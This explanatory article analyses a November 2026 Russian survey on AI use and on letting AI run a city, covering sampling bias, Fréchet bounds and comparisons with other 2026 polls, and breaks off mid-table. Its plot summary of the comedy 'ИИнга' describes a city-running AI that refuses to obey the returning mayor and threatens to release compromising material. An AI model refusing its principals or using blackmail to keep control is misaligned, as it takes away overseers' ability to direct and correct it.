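# The November 2026 Russian survey on letting AI run a city

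## What the survey asked and what people answered

In November 2026 the Russian film site Kino Mail and the streaming service Start published a survey of almost 6,000 people in Russia about artificial intelligence. Half of the respondents said they used AI regularly, but 77% would not let it run a city, even if it did the job better than a person. Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives funding from the country's digital ministry, reported the results on 17 November in *Пользуются, но не доверяют* ("They use it but don't trust it", 2026).

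Neither organiser is a polling company. Kino Mail is the film and television section of the Mail portal, which belongs to the internet company VK, formerly Mail.ru Group. Start is a subscription service founded in 2017 that makes much of what it shows, and its app listing advertises more than 200 series and films of its own. The mobile operator MegaFon at one point raised its stake in Start to 50%, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian telecom majors MegaFon and MTS invest in the startup space*. Start also had a programme to promote, a comedy about a neural network that takes control of a mayor and a city. The channel STS was due to begin showing it on 16 November, according to a notice in the newspaper Московская правда, *СТС покажет «ИИнгу»* (2026).

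"Neural network" (нейросеть) is the everyday Russian word for AI systems such as chatbots, and in Russian polls it is a synonym for AI. In this survey, regular use means using AI daily or several times a week.

How well the percentages represent Russians depends on how the two companies found their respondents. For a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random, so each member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, for example by clicking on a poll on a website, and they may differ from everybody else. Life.ru does not say which kind this was, though an opt-in sample seems far more likely for a poll by two entertainment services. The percentages therefore describe the respondents, although Life.ru's headline applies them to "Russians".

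### Use, purposes and fears

Life.ru reported these figures:

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Daily | 22% |
| | Several times a week | 28% |
| | At least once a month | 13% |
| | Never | 37% |
| Purpose | Work | 27% |
| | Household tasks | 24% |
| | Advice on personal matters | 21% |
| General attitude | Wary of AI | 46% |
| Fears | Errors and invented facts | 38% |
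| | Safety of personal data | 21% |
| | Large technical failures and excessive control by algorithms | 18% |
| | Losing work to AI | 15% |
| Would not let an algorithm decide | Choice of a partner | 25% |
| | Important life decisions | 24% |
| | Health | 21% |
| | Personal finances | 18% |
| Objectivity | AI can decide more objectively than a person in some disputes | 52% |
| Digital double | Frightened by the prospect of having one | 68% |
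| Running a city | Would not entrust it to AI, even if AI did better | 77% |

The "half" who use AI regularly is the sum of the 22% and the 28%. CNews' *Россияне не готовы платить за образовательные продукты, созданные на базе ИИ* (2026), an article from the same month about Russians' unwillingness to pay for AI-based educational products, also put regular use at 50% of citizens. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since "regularly" can mean different things in different questionnaires. CNews lists Mail's science project among the article's keywords, so the two surveys may share a parent company.

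At the other end, 37% of the respondents never use AI. Whoever these people were, they were not a crowd of enthusiasts.

The shares for the three purposes add up to 72%, but only 63% of the sample use AI at all (22 + 28 + 13), so the shares cannot be single answers from the whole sample. Users may have been able to tick several purposes, in which case 27% of all respondents, or 43% of users, use AI for work. Alternatively, only users may have answered the question, in which case 27% of users, or about 17% of all respondents, use it for work. Nothing in Life.ru's article shows which reading is correct. Under both, work ranked first, followed by household tasks, with personal advice a little behind.

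Another Mail survey, conducted a month earlier in October 2026, gave similar results. Mail's email service and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail questioned 1,765 people. According to Вечерняя Москва's *Россияне рассказали, какие задачи не готовы доверять искусственному интеллекту*, respondents actively used AI at work but preferred not to share personal information with it or involve it in their contact with people close to them. This is slightly at odds with the November survey, in which 21% said they take personal questions to a chatbot. Perhaps people don't count asking for advice as handing over personal information, or perhaps the two sites reached different people.

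Unreliable information was the most common fear by a wide margin. Chatbots are known to invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones, and regular users have probably seen this happen. The 18% for technical failures and excessive control is ambiguous. Life.ru's sentence could describe one answer option that combined the two worries, or two options that drew 18% each. Counting the 18% once brings the four published fears to 92%, which would fit a question that allowed one answer and left 8% for everything else. Counting it twice brings them to 110%, which is possible only if people could give more than one answer.

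Life.ru writes that "only" 15% worry about losing work to AI. If each respondent could name just one fear, the 15% chose unemployment over false information, leaked data and the other fears, and many others may worry about unemployment too.

### The condition "even if it does better"

A person may oppose letting AI run a city because they think it would run it badly, or because they think AI should not run one however well it performs. The first objection is about competence and the second is about legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Legitimacy can come from results or from the way decisions are made, such as through public hearings, a right of appeal, or elections in which residents who dislike a mayor's choices can vote for somebody else.

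An ordinary question about trust in AI mixes these objections together. The Kino Mail and Start survey asked respondents to suppose that AI does the job better than a person, and then say whether it should be allowed to do it. Taken at face value, a refusal on those terms must rest on something other than an expectation of bad work, such as the wish for a person in charge who can answer for decisions. 77% is therefore a more striking result than it would be without that condition.

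However, people sometimes ignore the premise of a hypothetical question. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case or a train time may find the premise absurd and answer as if asked whether today's AI should run a city. Some of the 77% probably did this, given that 38% of respondents were afraid of errors and made-up facts.

"Better" is also vague. It might mean better on average, but such a system could still fail badly on one winter night and leave half the districts without heating. A respondent who fears large technical failures can therefore accept the premise in full and still refuse because of the risk. There is also no single scale for good city government. Almost everyone would consider faster snow clearing an improvement, while moving money from roads to kindergartens is better for some residents and worse for others, and respondents were not told who judged. So the 77%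 contains an unknown mixture of objections to the right of AI to govern, disbelief in the premise and fear of rare disasters. One survey question cannot separate these reasons, though experimenters can do so by telling different groups of people different things about how well a machine performs.

Life.ru paraphrases the result and does not reproduce the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether "even if it does better than a person" was part of the question or part of one answer. If it was in the question, everyone who answered had to consider it. If it was in an answer, such as "no, even if it does better", someone who simply thought AI incompetent could have picked that answer because it was the closest available "no". That would weaken the result a good deal.

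The phrase "running a city" is ambiguous because the Russian word управление covers both government and technical management. One respondent may have pictured AI replacing the mayor, and another a program that sets the traffic lights. Either way, the natural reading is delegation, in which AI makes the final decision, rather than advisory use, in which AI proposes or analyses options and a person decides.

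A poll's result can change completely depending on whether people are asked about AI advising or AI deciding. On 26 November the local news site В городе N reported a survey by the bank Sber and the media company Rambler&Co that offered both options. According to *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026), 80% of respondents wanted AI to help people in important matters such as medicine or finance without deciding for them. Only 2% would let it decide independently, and only if its reliability had been checked. People who reject delegating decisions to AI can thus still be content to have its advice. Some of the 77% might well welcome an AI adviser in the mayor's office, but Life.ru gives no figure on that.

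### How many people use AI and still refuse it the city

Life.ru's title pairs use of AI with distrust of it. The article does not break down answers to the city question by how often people use AI, so it does not show how many users would also refuse to let AI run a city. If the same people answered all the questions, simple arithmetic can still put limits on that overlap.

Out of 100 typical respondents, 77 refuse to let AI run the city and 23 do not. Fifty of the 100 use AI regularly. Even if all 23 non-refusers are regular users, the other 27 regular users must be refusers. In general, if *a* per cent of the sample gave one answer and *b* per cent gave another, at least *a* + *b* − 100 per cent gave both, or zero if that number is negative. The percentage who gave both can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician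 Maurice Fréchet.

Here 50 + 77 − 100 = 27. At least 27% of the sample, some 1,600 people, both use AI regularly and refuse it the city, and they make up at least 54% of the regular users. The same sum works for other groups:

| Group | Share of sample | Refuse AI the city, at least | Minimum as share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Regular users | 50% | 27% | 54% |
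| All users | 63% | 40% | 63% |
| People who never use AI | 37% | 14% | 38% |
| People who think AI can be more objective in some disputes | 52% | 29% | 56% |
| People who did not say they were wary | 54% | 31% | 57% |

Rounding in the published shares could move these minimums by a percentage point or two. The error would be larger if the questions had different respondents, and the problem with the figures about purpose is a reason to consider that possibility.

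The result for all users is the strongest support for Life.ru's title. Of the whole sample, 77% refuse to let AI run the city and only 37% never use AI, so at least 40% use it monthly or more often and still refuse.

The figures do not show whether using AI makes people more or less willing to let it govern. Regular users make up half the sample, so the overall refusal rate of 77% could mean that 54% of regular users and 100% of everyone else refused, or the reverse, or that 77% of each group did. Daily users are 22% of the sample and people who did not refuse are 23%, so it is possible, though unlikely, that no daily user refused. Only a breakdown by frequency of use could rule that out.

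At least 29% of the sample think that AI can decide some disputes more objectively than a person but would still keep it from running a city. These views are consistent. The claim about objectivity is modest, since it covers only some disputes and Life.ru's verb means that people admit the possibility. Disputes also tend to come with a rule to apply, and the parties mostly want a judge to be impartial. Running a city involves deciding which goals to pursue, and impartiality gives a machine no obvious advantage in choosing between a tram line and a hospital wing.

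Wariness of AI does not explain the refusals either. Only 46% described themselves as wary, so at least 31% of the sample refused to let AI run the city without calling themselves wary. These people seem to object to giving AI this particular job.

The survey described a digital double that would talk to people and work in its owner's place. The prospect frightens 68%, a share closer to the 77% who refuse to let AI run the city, so at least 45% of the sample hold both views. People may dislike both ideas because each involves a machine taking over a person's role entirely, but this is only a guess, and fearing something is different from refusing to allow it.

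### Private decisions and the city

While 77% would refuse to let AI run a city, far fewer would keep it out of private decisions. The share who would refuse to let an algorithm choose their partner was 25%, about a third of the share for the city. It was 24% for important life decisions, 21% for health and 18% for finances.

That reading is almost certainly wrong. It would mean 75% of respondents were willing to let an algorithm pick their husband or wife, in a sample where 68% fear a digital double and 46% are wary of AI in general. Life.ru also presents these figures as evidence that people are especially reluctant to hand over decisions about private life, which makes no sense if three quarters have no objection.

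A better explanation is that each respondent picked one answer from a list. The four shares add up to 88%, and the remaining 12% could have chosen other options or none. This is an inference, because Life.ru does not describe the format, and a question that allowed several answers could also produce 88% if many people ticked nothing. If respondents could pick only one answer, someone who would not let an algorithm make any of the four decisions could record only one refusal. The 25% would then be the people who cared most about choosing a partner, and the share who would refuse to delegate that choice could be far higher, even 88% or more.

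Shares from such a list also depend on how many options it has. If the survey had also offered "bringing up children", some respondents would have chosen it instead, and the figures for partners and health would have fallen without anybody becoming more trusting. The city question had no competing options, since Life.ru reports its 77% separately, and it included a condition that does not appear with the private decisions. A fair comparison would need a separate yes-or-no question for each decision, all with the same premise that AI does better. The ranking within the list still has some meaning, although the difference between 25% and 24% is too small to interpret.

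### The other 23%

Life.ru does not report how the other 23% of respondents answered. Some may have said yes. Others may have been undecided, skipped the question or chosen a middle option such as AI under human supervision, if there was one. Support for letting AI run a city could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a quarter of the sample, and the lower part of that range would be close to the 2% in the Sber and Rambler&Co poll. Life.ru also gives no results by age, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the people open to an AI-run city are mostly young.

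## The television comedy behind the question, and the limits of the sample

Start had a reason to ask whether AI should run a city, because its new comedy, *ИИнга*, is about an AI that does. The title is a pun on the woman's name Inga and ИИ, the Russian abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

### The plot of *ИИнга*

The film site Фильм Про, in *Вышел трейлер сериала «ИИнга»* (2026), summarised the story when the trailer came out. Alexander Shchupkin, the mayor of Novopravdinsk, is a brilliant cynic who lives by unwritten rules, compromises and shady schemes. Yura, a local IT specialist, offers the mayor's office a trial of his AI model, whose name stands for "Artificial Intelligence of the Novopravdinsk City Administration". Shchupkin then goes on holiday, and the model fills in for him. It governs honestly and efficiently, with some help from Inga Petrovna, a teacher whose appearance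 Yura used for the model's avatar.

When the mayor returns, the AI refuses to obey him and threatens to release compromising material. He has to work with it and the real Inga, and gradually grows fond of both. A local businessman is less happy with them because his plans depend on the city's lack of transparency.

Московская правда adds that the series has 17 episodes and that the AI finds 1,437 problems in the city. The AI checks the roads and the water in the lake, tackles stalled building projects, rates the officials and eventually foils an attempt on the mayor's life. The writers, Alexander Danilov and Roman Angelin, mention Albania's AI minister as a real parallel and describe ИИнга as the mayor's lost conscience. At first it has no empathy and follows instructions exactly, and the mayor teaches it what people are like.

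In the plot, the AI does the job better than the person, which is almost exactly the survey's condition. The plot also suggests that an AI, once in charge, may not give the job back, which is a reason for refusing unrelated to bad work or rare disasters. A respondent who pictured something like this could accept that AI would govern well and still say no. The closest of the survey's published fears is excessive control by algorithms.

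However, the story's human mayor is crooked, and many viewers would presumably prefer an honest program to him. The survey compared AI with "a person", and respondents may have thought of a competent mayor, a corrupt one or their own.

### The dates, and whether the survey was publicity

The trailer appeared around 1 October 2026, and STS scheduled the premiere for 16 November. Life.ru published the survey results on the afternoon of 17 November.

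Life.ru's article does not mention the series, so the link between the survey and the comedy is an inference from their subject and timing. If the organisers wanted to acknowledge a connection, they would have done so in Kino Mail's account of the results, which the article links to.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mail's sites often publish surveys about AI. Its email service ran the October survey, and CNews reported another on 11 November, in which Hi-Tech Mail and the music service КИОН Музыка asked people about AI in art. Some Mail survey about AI would probably have come out close to the premiere whichever week STS had chosen.

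The subject is much better evidence. An AI that runs a city better than a person is an unusual thing to ask about, and one of the two organisers made a series with that premise. The question about a digital double fits too, since ИИнга appears in the likeness of a living teacher. The actors also talk in Московская правда about their own use of neural networks, so the publicity for the series already connected the plot with everyday use of AI. Start very likely had its own series in mind when it commissioned these questions.

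### What a sponsor decides

A sponsor can shape a survey's result without falsifying any answers, because it decides what to ask, how to phrase the questions, whom to invite and which results to put in the headline.

Companies tend to ask about their own business. The music service КИОН Музыка asked whether people would pay more for works made without AI. The online marketplace Ozon asked what people value in AI, and 33% of its respondents named help with choosing goods and services, according to RT's *Исследование: каждый третий россиянин пользуется ИИ ежедневно* (2026). Sber and Rambler&Co published their poll in the run-up to AI Journey, an international AI conference. As a result, people get asked about things they may never have considered, though this doesn't make their answers false. Few Russians probably had a settled opinion on AI mayors before November 2026, and people without a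 settled opinion are more influenced by how a question is worded.

The phrase "even if" can affect how people answer. The question "Would you entrust a city to AI if it did the job better than a person?" presents better performance as a reason to agree. With "even if", better performance becomes something to refuse in spite of, and refusing seems the expected response. If the questionnaire used Life.ru's phrase, the wording may have added a few points to the 77%. Including a safeguard, such as "if residents could switch it off at any time", would probably have lowered the figure.

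The answer options matter as much as the question. The Sber and Rambler&Co poll offered a middle option between AI that only helps (80%) and AI that decides alone (2%). According to В городе N, 13% would hand over simple tasks and leave complex ones to people. A yes-or-no question about letting AI decide would have made that 13% choose a side, so refusal could have come out anywhere from 80% to 93% without any change in opinion.

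The number of answers people may give also affects the results. Ozon's respondents could choose several, and RT reports that 33% to 35% ruled out AI for each of four areas: personal and life questions, health, large purchases and finances, and relationships. In the Kino Mail and Start survey, the shares for similar areas were 18% to 25%. The questions were not identical, but one would expect such a gap if Kino Mail and Start allowed only one answer.

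Life.ru apparently took its headline, "They use it but don't trust it", from Kino Mail, since the address of the Kino Mail article contains the same phrase in transliteration. The same data would have supported a headline about the 52% who think AI can be more objective than a person in some disputes, which would have given readers a rather different idea of what Russians think.

It is harder to see why Start would want a high refusal rate. A bank that sells AI services gains if the public trusts AI. The 77% refusal draws attention to a comedy about an AI mayor, but a finding that most people wanted an AI mayor would have drawn at least as much. The sponsor's interest therefore explains why the survey asked this question better than it explains why most people refused.

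The series may have influenced respondents if they answered after seeing the trailer or an advertisement, but Life.ru gives no dates for the fieldwork. The direction of any influence is also uncertain, since the blackmail might put people off an AI mayor and the crooked human might make them warm to it.

### What is known about the respondents

Life.ru does not report how the respondents were recruited, how old they were or where they lived. It also does not mention weighting, the usual correction in which a pollster counts the answers of an underrepresented group more heavily.

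Life.ru's article is consistent with several ways of running the survey. Kino Mail and Start could have put the questions on their own sites, which is the cheapest option and perhaps the first guess, or emailed them to subscribers. They could also have bought answers from an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually for a small reward, or hired a polling company to call telephone numbers at random.

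The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that every respondent subscribed to a streaming service. According to ПрофиСинема's *Рынок российских онлайн-кинотеатров за третий квартал 2026 года*, 53% of Russia's residents had a subscription in the third quarter of 2026, counting free and trial ones. The other 47% would have had no chance of taking part. If 77% of subscribers refuse to let AI run a city, they contribute 41 points to the national figure (0.53 × 77), and everyone else contributes between 0 and 47. The national share could in principle lie anywhere between 41% and 88%.

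Those limits are extreme, because people without a subscription are unlikely to all give the same answer. If 67% of them refused, ten points fewer than among subscribers, the national figure would be 72%. But a sample of subscribers alone could not show how large the gap was, or whether there was one.

### Sampling error and selection bias

News reports like to mention the size of a sample, and 6,000 is a lot of people. Size protects against sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample's result and the true figure for the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gave some answer, the 95% margin of error is

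1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the result varies from one random sample to the next. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With *p* = 0.77 and *n* = 5,900, that margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the interval would run from roughly 76% to 78%. A sample of 1,000 would have a margin of 2.6 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many people.

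The 1.1-point margin of error applies only if the organisers selected people at random. Even then, it leaves out selection bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ from the population in ways that affect their answers. A random telephone sample misses people who refuse every survey call, just as a poll on a film site misses people who never visit such sites.

Selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. If an invitation on a film site attracts people who dislike AI, it will keep attracting them, and 600,000 answers collected that way would be about as far from the truth as 6,000, despite a smaller reported margin of error.

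### Did the sample use AI more than other Russians?

Even without knowing how the respondents were recruited, one can compare them with respondents to other surveys on a measure the surveys share. AI use is the obvious choice, since it might well be related to opinions about AI.

The most useful comparison is with *Нейросети в нашей жизни* ("Neural networks in our life", 2026), from the state-owned Russian Public Opinion Research Center (VCIOM). The VCIOM survey covers internet users, whereas the Ozon survey covers people aged 18 to 55. Magram MR, a research company listed among the article's keywords, may have conducted the survey of educational products that CNews reported on 3 November. The figure in that report refers only to "citizens".

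| Survey | Published in 2026 | Respondents | Measure of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kino Mail and Start (Life.ru) | 17 November | Almost 6,000 people | Daily | 22% |
| | | | Daily or several times a week | 50% |
| | | | At least monthly | 63% |
| Educational products (CNews) | 3 November | "Citizens" | "Regularly" | 50% |
| Ozon (RT) | 2 October | Just over 1,000 people aged 18–55 | At least once a day | 32% |
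| VCIOM | 30 July | Internet users | At least once in the past year | 78% |
| | | | Weekly or more often | 58% of those users, or about 45% of all internet users |

The two figures of 50% are the closest match but also the least informative, given how vague "regularly" is.

Daily use is 22% in the film site's survey and 32% in Ozon's. If both samples were random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the gap must have another cause. Ozon's age limit is probably one. In RT's report, daily use reaches 45% among people aged 18 to 25, and Ozon's survey stops at 55, which leaves out the people who presumably use AI least. If people over 55 were a third of all adults and 12% of them used AI daily, including them would lower Ozon's figure to about 25%. Lowering it to 22% would require their daily use to be only 2%, which seems too low. Age therefore probably accounts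 for much of the gap, and the rest could come from the wording or from how either company found its respondents. Ozon's "AI services" might also include things that the film site's respondents didn't count as AI.

VCIOM's 58% figure is ambiguous. According to VCIOM's summary, 78% of internet users had used neural networks in the past year, "among them" 58% weekly or more often. Taken literally, this means 58% of the 78%, or 45% of internet users. The main text doesn't specify the group, so the 58% could also refer to all internet users. Kino Mail and Start's 50% falls between the two readings, but it covers people who use AI several times a week. Somebody who uses it exactly once a week would probably have had to choose "at least once a month". Under VCIOM's definition, the figure for the November sample would therefore be between 50% and 63%.

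It is a little surprising that 37% of the Kino Mail and Start respondents never use AI, when only 22% of VCIOM's internet users had gone a year without it. One would expect the audience of a film site and a streaming service to resemble internet users in general, or to be keener on technology. The answer options may explain part of the gap. The four published shares add up to 100%, and none covers people who use AI less than once a month. Someone who tried a chatbot twice in the spring counts as a user for VCIOM, but may well have ticked "never" for Kino Mail and Start. The November respondents may also have been older than the average internet user, or the organisers may have reached some people offline.

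The difference in dates matters less. VCIOM says the share of internet users with experience of AI rose from 73% to 78% in half a year. At that rate, it would have grown by about three points between July and November.

Given the differences in definition, these comparisons could easily hide an error of ten points in the share of regular users.

### How much such errors could change the 77%

To illustrate an error of that size with invented figures, suppose that 70% of regular users and 84% of everybody else refuse to let AI run a city. If half the sample are regular users, the total is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 84 = 77%, as in the survey. If regular users are actually 60% of the population, the total becomes 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 84 = 75.6%. The ten-point error in the share of regular users changes the result by only 1.4 points.

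The change in the total equals the error in the group's size multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 points. The real gap is unknown, but the published shares mean it can be at most 46 points (54% refusing in one group and 100% in the other). At that gap, a ten-point error would move the total by 4.6 points, to 72.4% or 81.6%, depending on which group refuses more. The large majority against an AI-run city therefore cannot be the result of having too many or too few AI users in the sample.

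This calculation relies on the big assumption that regular users who answered think like those who didn't, and likewise for everyone else. People who answer questions about AI may have stronger feelings about it than people who scroll past, and they could also differ in age, education or trust in their mayor. Weighting the sample to the correct share of AI users would not remove those differences. If the true refusal rate in both groups were ten points lower than in the sample, the estimated total would be ten points too high, and comparing rates of AI use would not reveal the error.

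A more direct way to express the problem is to ask how much likelier people who would refuse were to take part than everybody else. If they were twice as likely, each refusal in the sample should count half. The 77 refusals in every 100 answers shrink to 38.5, against 23 other answers, and the true share is 38.5 / 61.5, or 63%. Other ratios give these results:

| Chance that people who would refuse took part, compared with everybody else | True share who refuse, if the survey shows 77% |
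|---|---|
| Half as high | 87% |
| Two thirds as high | 83% |
| Equal | 77% |
| 1.5 times as high | 69% |
| Twice as high | 63% |
| Three times as high | 53% |

A ratio of 1.5 is plausible for a poll that people choose to answer, and it would move the result by eight points, about seven times the sampling error of a random sample this size. For the true share to be 50%, the ratio would have to be 3.3. Polls that anyone can join sometimes become that lopsided, typically when one side sends its supporters to vote, but it is hard to imagine anyone organising a campaign against replacing the mayor of Novopravdinsk.

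## Other Russian polls of 2026 on trusting AI and letting it decide

The 77% in Kino Mail and Start's survey would be easier to accept if a pollster had found something similar in a random sample. In July 2026, VCIOM asked people across Russia a similar question, whether AI should make decisions or only help people make them, though it did not ask about cities.

### VCIOM's poll on the ethics of AI

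VCIOM interviewed 1,600 people aged 18 and over by telephone on 3 July as part of its regular VCIOM-Sputnik survey. It selects the phone numbers at random, so this is a probability sample rather than a group of people who responded to a headline about AI. The state news agency RIA Novosti puts the margin of error at no more than 2.5 percentage points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample of 1,600 people.

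The results appeared on 27 July in VCIOM's *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence", 2026), a day after Vladimir Putin signed a law on the regulation of AI. Some of the questions go back to 2023:

| Opinion | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should use AI only in some areas of life | 67% | | 67% |
| People should use AI everywhere | 18% | | 19% |
| People should not use AI at all | 11% | | 9% |
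| Products, images and decisions made with AI need a label | 69% | 73% | 77% |

Opinions about where AI belongs have hardly moved. The two-point fall in outright opposition is about what chance could produce between two samples of 1,600. Demand for labels grew by eight points, which is too much for chance. (Its 77% has nothing to do with the 77% who refuse AI the city.)

These shares stayed the same while AI spread quickly, which is a little odd. The vague wording "some areas" may explain it, since the answer suits almost anyone who is neither an enthusiast nor an opponent. A person who meant spellchecking in 2023 and now also means tax returns would give the same answer both times. Support for using AI everywhere was higher among men (24%) and millennials (27% to 29%). The figure for men implies roughly 15% among women.

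VCIOM also asked whether AI can make decisions that follow ethical and moral norms. Only 6% thought it can today, 19% expected it to be able to within five years, and 34% thought it never would. The other 41% must have expected it to take longer or had no opinion. Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VCIOM, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that eight in ten do not believe algorithms can act ethically. He presumably meant today's algorithms, since only a third thought AI would never be able to. If so, about 27% expect it to take more than five years (80 − 19 − 34), and about 14% had no opinion.

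The result closest to the city question is that 82% accept AI only as an assistant that suggests options while a person decides. RIA Novosti and VCIOM's own summary both report this as a general opinion, but the technology site iXBT adds that the question concerned human life and health. If so, the 82% is about decisions like a doctor's and has little bearing on snow clearing or bus timetables. iXBT's version is probably right, because people who summarise polls are more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one.

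The remaining 18% include people with no opinion, and perhaps some of the 9% who oppose AI altogether and would reject it even as an adviser. So not all of the 18% want AI to decide.

In the VCIOM poll, 82% want to limit AI to advice, and 66% did not say that AI will never be capable of ethical decisions. At least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) are in both groups. Some of them may be judging today's systems and could change their minds as the systems improve. Others may want a person to decide however good AI becomes. VCIOM did not ask respondents to imagine an AI that does better than a person, so its poll cannot show how many hold each view.

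Mavrin's explanation is closer to the second. He told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that neural networks almost always outdo people at narrow tasks that can be reduced to rules, but that they have no inner criterion of truth and cannot bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. He expects the human role as final authority to matter more as AI spreads. Greater accuracy would not resolve an objection about responsibility, so it belongs with the objections to AI's right to govern. But this is a pollster's interpretation, and the published answers do not show how many respondents share it.

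### VCIOM's poll on money

On 25 and 26 August VCIOM asked 1,301 adults how they would use AI in their finances. Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, reported the results on 24 November:

| Use of AI | Share willing |
|---|---|
| Explaining financial terms and documents | 44% |
| Giving a second opinion on financial decisions | 36% |
| Explaining economic events | 31% |
| Choosing bank products | 23% |
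| Planning savings | 19% |
| Keeping track of income and spending | 16% |
| Handling routine operations, such as paying bills and topping up savings | 15% |
| Paying off debts and planning for a pension | 11% |
| Major decisions, such as buying or renting a home, repaying a loan early or investing | 9% |

According to Vesti's headline, fewer than 10% would entrust major financial decisions to AI. In the article itself, 9% are ready to turn to AI when they make such decisions, which means using it as an adviser. For routine operations, 15% would hand the job over to AI. So more people would let AI carry out a routine operation than would consult it about a major decision. With 1,301 respondents, the six-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

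It is harder to explain why 36% want a second opinion from AI but only 9% would turn to it for a major decision. People may be willing to ask a chatbot about card fees but not about a mortgage. Or they may have taken "turning to AI" for a major decision to mean following its recommendation, in which case the question was partly about delegation after all.

The same poll gives indirect evidence about people who might accept that AI does better. In it, 67% of respondents think they manage their own money better than a neural network would, which leaves 33% who do not claim this. Only 9% would turn to AI for major decisions, so at least 24% don't claim to be better than AI but still wouldn't turn to it for a major decision. Some of them were surely just undecided about who manages money better, so this is weaker evidence than a direct question would give.

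Vesti also gives the breakdown by experience that is missing for the city question. The share who would turn to AI for major decisions was 17% among people aged 18 to 29, 14% among those who rate their own financial literacy highly, and 21% among both experienced users of neural networks and people who pay for a subscription. Experienced users were more than twice as willing as the average respondent, though about four in five were still unwilling. Using AI may build confidence in it, but people who were confident from the start are also more likely to become heavy users and to pay.

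Reluctance to share financial data is a further obstacle. Although 54% would give AI more information about themselves in return for accurate recommendations, only 15% would show it their account transactions. Without data on a person's income and spending, AI can give little useful advice on whether they can afford a flat.

### What the company polls asked

In the Sber and Rambler&Co poll, 80% favoured AI that only helps, 13% favoured handing it simple tasks and 2% favoured letting it decide alone. The 80% is very close to VCIOM's 82%. According to В городе N, more than 2,000 internet users answered on Rambler&Co's own sites between 13 and 18 November. The sample was opt-in, but the news agency Prime reports the 80% as a share of Russian residents.

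The agreement with VCIOM's random sample suggests that visitors to a media company's websites are fairly typical of Russians on this question, or at least not wildly different. The two questions were also similar, since both described AI as a helper and both probably mentioned health. Neither result can directly confirm the 77% for a city, but they make it less likely that Kino Mail and Start reached an unusually suspicious group.

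Sber and Rambler&Co also asked what would raise people's trust in neural networks:

| What would raise trust | Share |
|---|---|
| Being able to turn to a live specialist at any moment | 37% |
| Explanations of the reasons for AI's answers | 25% |
| Published results of independent checks | 24% |
| Openness from developers about how models work and how they improve them | 14% |

The most popular answer would let people leave the automated process. Only the independent checks would show how well the AI performs, and fewer than a quarter chose them. Since only 2% would let even a verified AI decide important matters alone, most people who want such checks evidently want a better assistant.

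The four shares add up to 100%, so each person probably gave one answer, and "nothing would" does not seem to have been an option. Sber develops AI models and sells services that use them, so it has more reason to ask how to raise trust than whether trust should rise.

People can value AI's work in medicine without wanting it to make the decisions. Asked where AI will do the most good, 27% of the respondents chose medicine, where they expect faster and more accurate diagnoses. Only science got more, with 30%, while urban development and transport got 13%. Yet medicine was also one of the examples in the question where 80% did not want AI to decide. More generally, 43% expected neural networks to make life harder over the next five years.

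Sber has also published a figure more favourable to AI. In July the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported on six years of monitoring by a Sber laboratory, in which more than 80% of Russians supported the development of AI. If that share and the 80% against letting AI decide both applied to the whole population, at least 60% of people would hold both opinions.

In October, Odnoklassniki, a social network that belongs to VK, ran a poll about using AI in private messages with Mail's science site, Nauka Mail. More than 2,700 people answered on the science site, so this too was an opt-in sample. Lenta.ru reported that 34% accept AI for correcting mistakes or improving a text, and another 10% accept sending a message that AI wrote if the sender checks it first. Fewer than 1% accept fully automatic replies in a person's name, and 47% want people to write their private messages without AI.

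Nearly all respondents rejected automatic replies, presumably because they want a message from a friend to come from the friend. Competence and the harm a mistake could do have little to do with it, since a neural network can certainly write a birthday greeting and few of these messages can have serious consequences. The result fits the fear of a digital double in Kino Mail and Start's survey, and the reluctance to involve AI in close relationships in the October survey by Mail's email service.

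Russians are split over whether AI should touch their private messages: 47% want no AI in them, while 45% accept some form of help (34 + 10 + 1), including the 34% who would let it correct their messages. This summarizes the results as accurately as the opening of Lenta.ru's article, which says that Russians see AI primarily as an assistant under human control.

In spring 2026, sociologists at ITMO University's centre for e-government technologies surveyed residents of St Petersburg and found a similar division between areas of life. CNews reported that 98% of respondents knew about AI, and that they trusted it readily in everyday life but were guarded about it in medicine and public administration. More than half used it at least once a week. The results cover only St Petersburg, a large and well-educated city.

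### The polls that report high trust

Other polls published in 2026 suggest that most Russians trust AI. In July, RIA Novosti reported that 61% of respondents to an Ozon poll trusted AI, 12% fully and 49% somewhat. Another 29% were neutral, 8% somewhat distrusted it, and the remaining 2% or so distrusted it outright. The sample was 1,500 people aged 18 to 55.

The age limit probably raised the overall trust figure, because outright distrust was most common among respondents over 45. If people over 55 make up a third of adults and 40% of them trust AI, the national figure would be 54% (61 × ⅔ + 40 × ⅓). It would fall below half only if fewer than about 28% of people over 55 trusted AI.

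Ozon's question, as RIA Novosti reports it, was about trusting AI in general and did not specify a task. Respondents were probably thinking of what they already used AI for, most commonly generating text, images and video (52%), translating (about half) and finding goods (45%). Trusting AI with these tasks is very different from trusting it to run a city. Andrei Dyadyunov, who heads generative AI development at Ozon, cautioned that people should treat AI's recommendations as help in making decisions, not as unconditional truth.

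Faves Communications, a public relations agency, had a more specific question. It asked 1,509 internet users in October whether they trusted the AI-written answers that search engines now show. According to CNews, 68% did, up from 43% in 2025. The published answers show what that total contains:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Relies on AI's answers if they link to authoritative sources | 35% |
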